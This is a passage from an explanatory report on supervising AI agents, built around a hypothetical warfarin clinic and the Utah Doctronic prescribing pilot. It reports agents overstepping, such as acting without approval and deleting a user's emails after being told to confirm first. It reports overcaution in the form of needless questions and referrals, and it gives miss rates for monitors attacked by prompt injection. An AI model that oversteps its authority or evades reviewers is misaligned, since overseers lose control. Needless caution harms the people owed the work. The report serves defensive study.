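Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often when doing these tasks than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had seemed the least likely to act without permission, asked in 47.5% of cases when judging actions and in 4.2% when doing the tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Even so, a hospital should not rely on a vendor's test in which the model only describes what it would do.

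Unnecessary questions also weaken oversight. Suppose six of an agent's 600 hourly actions need approval, and it asks for approval for 60% of those and 20% of the others, which is close to how Claude Opus 4.8 judged the scenarios. The reviewer would get about 119 unnecessary questions an hour and fewer than four useful ones, which would fill the hour at 30 seconds each. She would be right to approve about 97% of them, so she would learn to approve without reading. The agent would also take two or three actions an hour without the approval they needed. Real routine actions are less ambiguous than the benchmark's, so the rate of unnecessary questions should be lower. Even at 2%, though, they would outnumber the useful ones by about three to one.

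In tests, when a written policy determined the right decision, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. The cases were simple and artificial, but the result suggests that people should make more of these decisions before the agent starts.

### Setting the rules in advance

In what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight, a person sets the conditions under which an agent may act, lets it act, inspects what it did and revises the conditions. They argue that approving every step removes the benefit of having an agent, while occasional reviews of overall results come too late to prevent some harms.

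Their example is a secretary agent that handles the correspondence of a research group's leader. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Its instructions would have four parts, which could also apply to the clinic:

| Part | Secretary agent | Warfarin clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep her correspondence moving | Keep each patient's INR in range |
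| Limits of authority | May decline minor requests but not share confidential work | May change warfarin by up to 10% but no other drug |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Supporting her students matters to her | A missed dose is more likely than a sudden change in need |
| Conditions for escalation | A request unlike any it has handled | An unreadable photo, or an operation in the next month |

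Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason. When the group leader reviews them together, she sees that most were with students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She had never written down that students should take priority over journalists, so she adds that rule. She might have missed the problem if she had approved each refusal separately.

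In the clinic, the proposed 6 mg would exceed the 10% limit, so the order would go to a doctor even though the system had not detected that it misread the photo. A limit on the size of an action can catch an error that nobody foresaw, but this one would not catch an unnecessary increase of 5%.

The method still requires a person's approval when the conditions for escalation are met, and that person needs time and evidence. Baum and colleagues add that an organisation must treat the time for inspecting and revising as non-negotiable. Their account covers one person supervising agents in one setting, and they leave cases where several people share control for later work.

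### Is this only an illusion of control?

Written rules and regular inspections look like control even if nobody reads the reports and the agent ignores the rules. Baum and colleagues accept that their method can become such a pretence, and claim only that it makes the pretence easier to detect. They argue this is because the rules must include reasons, the records must show patterns across many actions, and the person who set the rules must answer for the results.

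Yan's experiment gives the objection some support. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the overreaching actions came back to them, they approved two-thirds. Yet they reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

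But the experiment tested only the first half of the method, because people set broad rules once, for a single simulated day, and could not inspect the results and revise them. Late in recruitment, Yan also assigned new participants only to this group, which weakens the comparison. The firm rules did work, and "never" blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions it covered. Most of the weakness came from rules that left the decision open.

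A rule also needs software to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Enforcement can fail too. When Yan used a language model to sort tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

Organisations can test for the illusion. Baum and colleagues say that an agent follows a reason only if changing the reason would change its behaviour. The clinic could lower the limit from 10% to 5% in a test copy of the system and check that more orders reach a doctor. It could also count how many inspections have led to a new rule. If none have after a year, the existing rules may be excellent, but it is more likely that nobody is inspecting closely.

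### Checking a random sample afterwards

Inspecting a random sample of an AI system's actions can reveal mistakes that risk-based review misses, because the sample includes actions that seemed routine. It also gives a fair estimate of how common those mistakes are.

In the earlier example, a faulty update causes three wrong orders a day among the clinic's 150. A doctor who carefully checks 15 orders at random each day has about a 27% chance of drawing at least one wrong order on the first day, and about an 80% chance within five working days. By then 15 wrong orders will have gone out, about half as many as if the clinic had waited two weeks for a patient to bleed. If she recognises only half of the wrong orders she draws, her chance of finding one within five days falls to 54%.

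Reviewing a sample of orders after they are placed can't undo the bad ones, and it will usually miss a very rare error, however serious. Such reviews also help more with familiar problems than with new ones. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that a retrospective audit of one working agent system would have prevented none of its failures in advance but blocked 87% of repeats. People who looked at the output as users had found about 70% of the system's incidents.

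### Planting errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers are doing by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch. A sample of the agent's work does not show this. Anthropic's experiment with disguised commands used this method. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all their agents' activity and report the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss.

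The clinic needs to plant many errors to measure its doctors' catch rate reliably. If it plants ten and the doctors catch six, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. At one planted error per hundred orders, the clinic would take about three months to plant 100.

Planted errors can give misleading results if they are easier to spot than real ones. A doctor could reject a 60 mg dose without looking at the photo beside it, so a better test of whether she checks the photo is a plausible 6 mg dose beside a picture of untouched tablets. The clinic must also block every planted order from reaching a patient, including those the doctor approves. If managers use the results to punish individuals, doctors may start rejecting anything unusual.

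### When to relax approval

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including researchers, officials and staff of AI companies, agreed that requirements for human approval of an agent's actions should depend on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also agreed that organisations should relax these requirements only as an agent shows that it is reliable. They acknowledged that governance frameworks and regulation had not yet caught up with this approach.

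A long run of approvals does not show that a system is reliable. A doctor might approve 2,000 orders in a row because they were all correct or because she had stopped reading them. A careful check of randomly chosen orders is better evidence. If doctors examine 300 and find no errors, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided the doctors would have recognised an error. That might be good enough for booking blood tests, which are easy to cancel, but not for changing doses. The evidence also applies only to the version of the system that produced those orders, so after a major update, doctors should go back to approving orders until the clinic has checked the new version.

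### Keeping reviewers able to do the work

As people hand over more of a task, they may lose the skill to judge it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain some of the drop.

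A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant after adjustment, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%.

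AI may help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

These doctors still performed the examinations themselves while the AI pointed things out. A doctor who only approves warfarin orders gets much less practice, so her skills could fade faster, though none of these studies tested that. The clinic could have each doctor set the dose for a few patients every week before seeing the system's proposal. This would keep the doctors in practice and show whether they could take over if the system failed.

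## What should be checked before a model's output is acted on?

A doctor at the warfarin clinic has limited time, so the system should prompt her about an order only when her answer is likely to be worth the interruption. Otherwise, it can place the order itself or leave the dose unchanged.

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), showed how software could choose between doing nothing, asking the user, and acting. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked her if it was higher, and opened her calendar and filled in the appointment if it was higher still. The two thresholds came from comparing the expected value of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted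 by its probability.

Asking LookOut's users whether they wanted a meeting was enough, because they knew the answer. But a doctor asked to approve a dose may approve a wrong one, so a clinic's calculation also has to include the doctor's errors.

### Act, ask or hold back

Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right. A right action brings a benefit *b*, a wrong one does harm *c*, and holding back counts as zero. (The benefit of a right dose change therefore includes avoiding the harm of the old dose.) Asking costs *a*. Suppose the reviewer stops a share *h* of wrong actions and never stops a right one. The expected values are:

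- Act: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- Ask: *pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*c* − *a*
- Hold back: 0

Acting beats holding back when *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). Asking beats acting only if the harm the reviewer is expected to prevent, (1 − *p*)*hc*, exceeds the cost of asking, *a*, so acting beats asking when *p* > 1 − *a*/(*hc*). Asking beats holding back when *p* > [*a* + (1 − *h*)*c*]/[*b* + (1 − *h*)*c*].

Suppose, with invented figures, that a right change to the warfarin dose is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 990, and interrupting a doctor costs 1. Without a reviewer, the system should act only if *p* is above 0.99. With one, the best choice depends heavily on how many errors she stops:

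| Wrong orders the doctor stops | Hold back if *p* is below | Act without asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 60% | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| 13.6% | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| 5% | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Between the two limits, the system should ask a reviewer. Asking is the best choice almost everywhere if the reviewer is perfect, but only between about 0.990 and 0.993 if the reviewer stops 13.6% of errors. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's experiment with software testers and is only an illustration, since doctors reviewing doses could do much better or worse.

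If *p* is 0.98, for example, placing the order without asking loses 10 points on average. Asking a perfect reviewer gains 8.8 points, but asking the weak one loses 8.3, so if only the weak reviewer is available, the system should leave the dose unchanged. Many organisations send doubtful cases to a person without knowing how many errors that person catches.

Asking too often may also lower *h*, since the testers stopped fewer commands late in their sessions. With the clinic's figures, asking is never the best choice when the reviewer stops fewer than about 10% of errors.

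It also matters whom the system asks. The patient knows whether he took his tablets, and texting him is easier than taking up a doctor's time. A system that holds back can still do something useful. Horvitz recommended that software do less, but correctly, when it is uncertain, so when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the most relevant week. Similarly, the clinic's system could book an earlier blood test instead of changing the dose.

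Any threshold for acting implies a number for the harm of an error, as Horvitz noted, even if a clinic might object that nobody can quantify the harm of a bleed. If the clinic lets the system act whenever *p* is above 0.95, it is treating a wrong order as 19 times as bad as a right one is good.

### Can the system's confidence be trusted?

The calculation works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 99% of the time when it reports 99%. Suppose it reports 99.5% on every order but is right on only 95% of them. With the weak reviewer, the rule is to act without asking, for an expected gain of 5 points an order, but the clinic would actually lose an average of 40 points an order.

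Agents can be much more overconfident than this. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models hard research questions and a search engine, and asked them to state their confidence at every step. Halfway through the longer runs, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still far too high.

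A clinic could correct a steady bias by relabelling the confidence scores, as long as right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones. At the end of a run, the successful run had the higher confidence in about 85% of random pairings of a successful and a failed run. Halfway through, the figure was no more than 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues think midway confidence is less informative because agents often abandon one line of search for another, so early confidence concerns a path that the agent may not finish. It was more informative in coding tasks, where agents switched less.

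The clinic's system should therefore estimate its confidence after it has finished reading and before it places the order. The estimate must take into account the earlier steps as well as the last one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticises existing methods for typically judging confidence from the final action alone. In the clinic, that action might be a sensible dose calculation based on a misread photo.

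Training can make a model's confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model when its confidence at each step matched whether the whole task eventually succeeded. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. That could be enough to decide which of two drafts to read first, but the limits for the weak reviewer are only 0.003 apart. The clinic would need thousands of carefully checked orders just to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 0.7%.

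### Abstention

A system abstains when it withholds an answer because its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose 30 of a clinic's 1,000 orders are wrong, and the system abstains on the 200 it is least sure about. If 26 of the errors are among those 200, the other 800 contain only four, an error rate of 0.5%. If the errors are spread evenly, the 800 contain 24 and the error rate is still 3%, so the clinic's doctors have 200 extra cases to handle and the remaining orders are no safer.

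A threshold that works in testing can fail when conditions change. If the pharmacy switches to pill boxes with tinted lids, the system may misread many more photos while its confidence scores stay just as high. It would abstain as rarely as before, and a larger share of the orders it places would be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set misses the right one at no more than a known rate. Suppose doctors have established whether the right decision was to raise, keep or lower the dose for 999 past patients. For each of these patients, the clinic looks up the probability the system assigned to the right decision, then takes the tenth-lowest of these probabilities as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.20, the set for each new patient contains every decision to which the system assigns a probability of at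 least 0.20.

If the system gives raising the dose a score of 0.96, the set contains only that decision and the system can act. If it gives raising the dose 0.70 and keeping it 0.25, the set contains both decisions and the system should ask a doctor. On average, at least 99% of the sets will contain the right decision. This holds even for a poor model, though more of its sets will contain several decisions.

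The guarantee applies to all patients taken together, not specifically to those on whom the system acts. If half the sets contain a single decision, up to 2% of those decisions could be wrong without violating the guarantee. With the figures above, the clinic would lose by acting on them at that error rate.

It also requires new patients to resemble the 999. Since the pill box changed, they no longer do. The sets may now miss the right decision far more than 1% of the time while looking the same as before. To find out, the clinic has to compare recent sets with doctors' own decisions on a random sample, and recalculate the cutoff if too many are wrong.

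### The right patient and current data

Ordinary software can also run checks that do not depend on the system's confidence. Before an order goes out, it can confirm that the blood test, photo and prescription carry the same name and date of birth, and that the test is recent.

The system should also reread the current dose just before changing it. If a doctor changes the dose to 5.5 mg while the system is still working, an order based on the old 5 mg could overwrite her decision. Many databases can prevent this with a version number. The system submits its order with the version number from the record it read, and the database rejects the order if the record has changed since.

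These checks catch mix-ups and stale data. They miss information that is current and correctly labelled but wrong, such as "all doses taken".

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule, such as a maximum dose, gives the same result every time, and the model's reasoning cannot change it. The rule is best built into the tool that the system uses to send orders. Safin and Balta call this tool fencing, which can restrict the records a tool may reach or the values it accepts. If the model tries to order 60 mg and the maximum is lower, the tool rejects the order.

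Rules miss errors inside their limits, and small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose the clinic allows dose changes of up to 10%. Four increases of 9% would each pass, but together they would raise the dose by 41%. The clinic therefore needs a second limit on the total change over, say, a month.

Applying some rules also requires judgment, such as "do not change drugs before surgery" when the record mentions only a "procedure". Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose using fixed rules for explicitly forbidden actions and a language model for ambiguous ones. This seems sensible, though they have not tested it. The model should be able to add restrictions but not lift fixed ones.

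### Limiting what the system can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. The clinic's system needs to change warfarin doses, so it should be able to edit that one field in the prescribing record and not the patient's aspirin entry. This prevents changes outside that field, including ones nobody thought to forbid. It can't prevent a wrong warfarin dose, because the system must be able to change that dose.

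Read-only access goes further and prevents the system from changing anything. If the system misreads a photo, it can then cause harm only if a person believes the result, as in ordinary decision support. But a system that can read private records can still expose them if it can also send messages, and the agent in the Medicare incident caused trouble largely by reading. It is therefore safer not to give the same system access to both sensitive data and the outside world.

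Willison, the developer who questioned Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, favours this approach and wants to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. But an agent with less access can do less, and organisations usually buy agents for their ability to act.

### A preview or trial run

A preview shows what an action would change before it takes effect. The wording of a software command may not be enough to show this. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to clear out old files and rebuild a program. A separate file specifies what the command deletes, so the same command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

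The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It writes a short report of which files the command read or changed and any attempts to connect to the outside. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

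For their test, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool did something harmful that was not apparent from the command. They paired each one with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
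| Agent sees its changes and can undo them | 35.3% | – |
| Caper's reviewer without the trial run | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's reviewer with the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the trial run, the reviewer prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless twins, because it could not tell them from the harmful tasks. The test favours Caper, since its designers chose tasks whose commands did not reveal the harm. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from another benchmark with more varied harms, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no check. The version of auto mode in these tests used an OpenAI model as its reviewer instead of Anthropic's own.

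A trial run still needs a capable reviewer. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker reviewer, it blocked far fewer harmless versions of the dangerous tasks with the trial run's report than without it. However, 33.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with the report, compared with 25.5% without it. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to the system.

In the clinic, a trial run on a copy of the record would show that an order also cancelled the patient's aspirin. It would not catch the misread photo, because the preview would show the planned dose change, from 5 mg to 6 mg.

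### Delay and undo

The clinic could hold each order for a few hours before sending it to the patient. Safin and Balta recommend a version of this called write staging, in which the system writes a draft and a separate step makes it final. Until then, anyone can discard the draft without touching the real record. A delay helps catch an error only if someone checks the order or new information arrives, such as a reply from the patient. It is also unsuitable for urgent treatment.

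Undoing an action after it has taken effect reduces the harm *c*. If the clinic could reverse enough wrong orders before the evening tablet to cut the average harm from 990 points to 90, acting would be better than holding back once *p* exceeded 0.90, instead of 0.99.

However, somebody has to notice that an action needs undoing, and relying on the agent that took it is risky. In the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent that could see and undo its changes undid something in 66 runs. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. On the larger benchmark, the option to undo left about as much harm (21.2%) as no check at all (19.7%). Wu and colleagues also point out that nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it.

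### Spending and rate limits

A limit on how much a system can spend, or how many actions it can take in an hour, caps the damage whatever the cause. If a purchasing agent can spend $500 a day, a runaway loop can spend at most $500 before the next day. The clinic could stop the system and call a doctor if the system tries to change more than five doses in ten minutes.

These limits catch repeated orders and sudden mass errors, but miss errors that build up slowly. The faulty update described earlier caused three wrong orders a day, too few to exceed any sensible hourly limit. The limit should also apply to all copies of the system combined, because ten agents with a $500 limit each can spend $5,000.

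### An automated reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, one model reviews another's actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the user's rules apply first. Read-only and other routine actions then go ahead, and most of the rest go to a second model that allows or blocks them. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

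By default, the reviewer blocks the following kinds of action, among others:

- sending sensitive data outside the organisation
- changing live systems
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- giving people or programs new permissions
- irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session
- disabling security tests

It also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "wait until I review". But it rereads the conversation each time to find them, so a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long transcript. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

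When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user must approve actions manually again. If no user is available, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with other work. Actions also do not run if the reviewer fails to give a verdict. The clinic should copy this last feature so that orders don't go through unchecked when its own check fails.

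Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the reviewer's design as of March. A fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, decides whether to allow or block each action. A second stage reasons more carefully about any action the first would block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

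Because dangerous actions are rare, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would wrongly block about five actions for every one it rightly blocked. That is tolerable when the agent only has to try again after a false alarm, but it would be a heavy burden on doctors if they had to check each one.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material its tools returned. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. However, it often can't verify the agent's facts. In the clinic, such a reviewer could stop the system from cancelling aspirin that nobody had mentioned, but without the photo it couldn't determine that the tablets were still in the box.

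In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, however, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### Testing the reviewer with attacks

A reviewer that catches ordinary mistakes may fail against someone trying to defeat it. Anthropic therefore had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions for two weeks. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%.

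That figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, so a set that Apollo withheld provides better evidence. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement went beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. But it also missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Testers should therefore rerun the old attacks after every change, since a fix can cause new misses.

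A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, repeating each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol, running with the comparable feature in OpenAI's coding agent.

This result is weak evidence about the reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without it. In that case 0.09% of attacks succeeded, which would be about two of 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model. The 720 attempts were repeats of 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. Even if none of the 72 ever works, up to about 4% of similar scenarios still might.

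Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had tricked Claude Code into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was as designed.

Results also vary greatly with the kind of task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. A clinic that wants to know how often a reviewer would miss an unauthorized order has to test the reviewer on its own kind of orders, including vague requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

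### A log

A log lets the clinic find out what happened and who was affected, though it doesn't prevent anything by itself. If it records which version of the software read each photo, the clinic can identify every patient who had an order after a faulty update and phone only them, instead of all 3,000 patients.

Cheng and colleagues propose a log that starts with the agent's goal, limits, permissions and settings, then records each action it took, each tool it used, the information it relied on, when it asked for help, and what people approved or overruled. For the warfarin order, the clinic should also log the photo itself, because a log containing only the words "all doses taken" would repeat the mistake.

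Cheng and colleagues also want the log to include the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can suggest where to look, but it cannot replace a record made by the software around the agent. A complete log also contains private data that needs protection. Caper's reports address part of this problem. For example, they record that a command exposed a password but do not copy the password.

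## When should a system be allowed to act without prior approval?

Suppose doctors at the warfarin clinic have carefully checked several hundred of the system's proposed doses and found hardly any errors, and the vendor now suggests letting the system place orders without a doctor's approval. The good results make this worth considering, but they only show what the system is capable of, and the clinic still has to decide whether to allow it.

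### Capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues build their framework on this distinction. A review team first rates what a system is technically able to do, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. The team then assesses the risk at that level and chooses a lower one if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even when a person starts every task, the organisation should redesign the system instead of deploying it. Employers already treat staff this way. For example, a new pharmacist may be able to approve an unusual order but still need a colleague's signature.

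ExxonMobil gives both systems in the paper less autonomy than they could handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job from a single instruction, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could also carry out tasks, but it only gives advice. Staff can compare repaired data with the original source and reverse a bad repair, but they often cannot verify a conclusion about an oil well, and they cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is underground.

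Zheng and colleagues report no results from either deployment, so the examples show how the method works but not whether the resulting levels were right. The method also depends on a risk assessment that each organisation must supply. The clinic would still have to decide whether an error rate of 1% is low enough, and how many orders doctors must check to establish that rate.

### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

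Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. In October 2025, the Office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions, a task that normally requires a licensed professional. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

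The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the process for renewing a prescription. Patients prove their identity and upload a photo of their pill bottle or its label. The system reads the name, drug and dose, then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for more recent records. This gives some protection against a misread photo. The system also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can renew the prescription for another 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system.

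The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The system may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. The list includes two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not warfarin. The warfarin clinic's order for 6 mg would therefore break the rules on both the drug and the change of dose.

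Doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm to patients that it learns of. It must also supply excerpts from randomly chosen cases. Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its exemption. The initial term ran until October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the Office.

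The plan uses how often doctors agree with the system as a benchmark for each phase, but sets no pass mark. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

### The first five months

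Doctronic's system went live in January 2026 and was still in its first phase when the state published five months of results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out as follows:

| System's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
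|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 (91%) | 65 (9%), wanting more information |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | 193 (69%) | 87 (31%), finding the system too cautious |

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it. Neither doctor endorsed renewal in the remaining 22 or so of the 720 cases.

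The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second review could change a disagreement to an agreement but not the reverse. If two doctors each objected to 9% of renewals at random, both would object to fewer than 1%, and the system would score over 99% whatever it had recommended.

The State of Utah offers a better defence of the 91% in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the Medical Licensing Board. Officials said that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. If so, even a system as good as the doctors would probably have scored about 91%. But then the score cannot be used to tell how much of the disagreement came from the system's errors.

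Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The first phase was meant to cover 250 patients, so the total may well have been lower. Even 250 requests would include only about 180 recommended renewals. If five of those had neither doctor's endorsement, the true rate of recommended renewals that neither doctor would endorse could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

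The data also came from Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. Those doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they would have had trouble noticing a problem its questions didn't cover. The 97% would fall just short of the threshold the state set for Legion, though the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements it had analysed above "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence of how safe the system would be alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal first. Outside testers also found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the Office judged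 that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

The unnecessary referrals seem to have done little harm. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), those patients got a telehealth appointment with a person. Officials welcomed the caution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it. But one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, the five-month results would no longer describe the system in use. Tuning might turn many of the 87 overcautious referrals into renewals, but also some of the 193 that doctors considered necessary.

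### The call for suspension

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgment about whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it interacts with anything else the patient now takes. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

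The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also cited the monthly reports and their power to cancel.

This is a good answer for the first phase if the doctors' review is effective, though the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that it is. It is weaker for the second phase, when a doctor looks at a renewal only after the pharmacy has received it. The officials said Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving on, but did not say what level of safety would be enough.

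The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the Board in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The Board and the Office have since set up a joint working group.

### The dispute over patients' records

Critics also objected that the system does not have patients' full medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not his blood tests, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. The system has to rely on the patient for that information. A patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well and report nothing unusual, even though his usual dose has become dangerous.

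In a memorandum on the dispute, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) conceded much of this. It accepted that records matter most in the treatment of long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. But it argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review, and pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription in some circumstances from the dispensing history alone. The Office considered three options:

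| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
| Strict | Obtain the patient's records, or hold a free telehealth appointment, before renewing |
| Middle | Recommend one of these, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| No change | Carry on as before |

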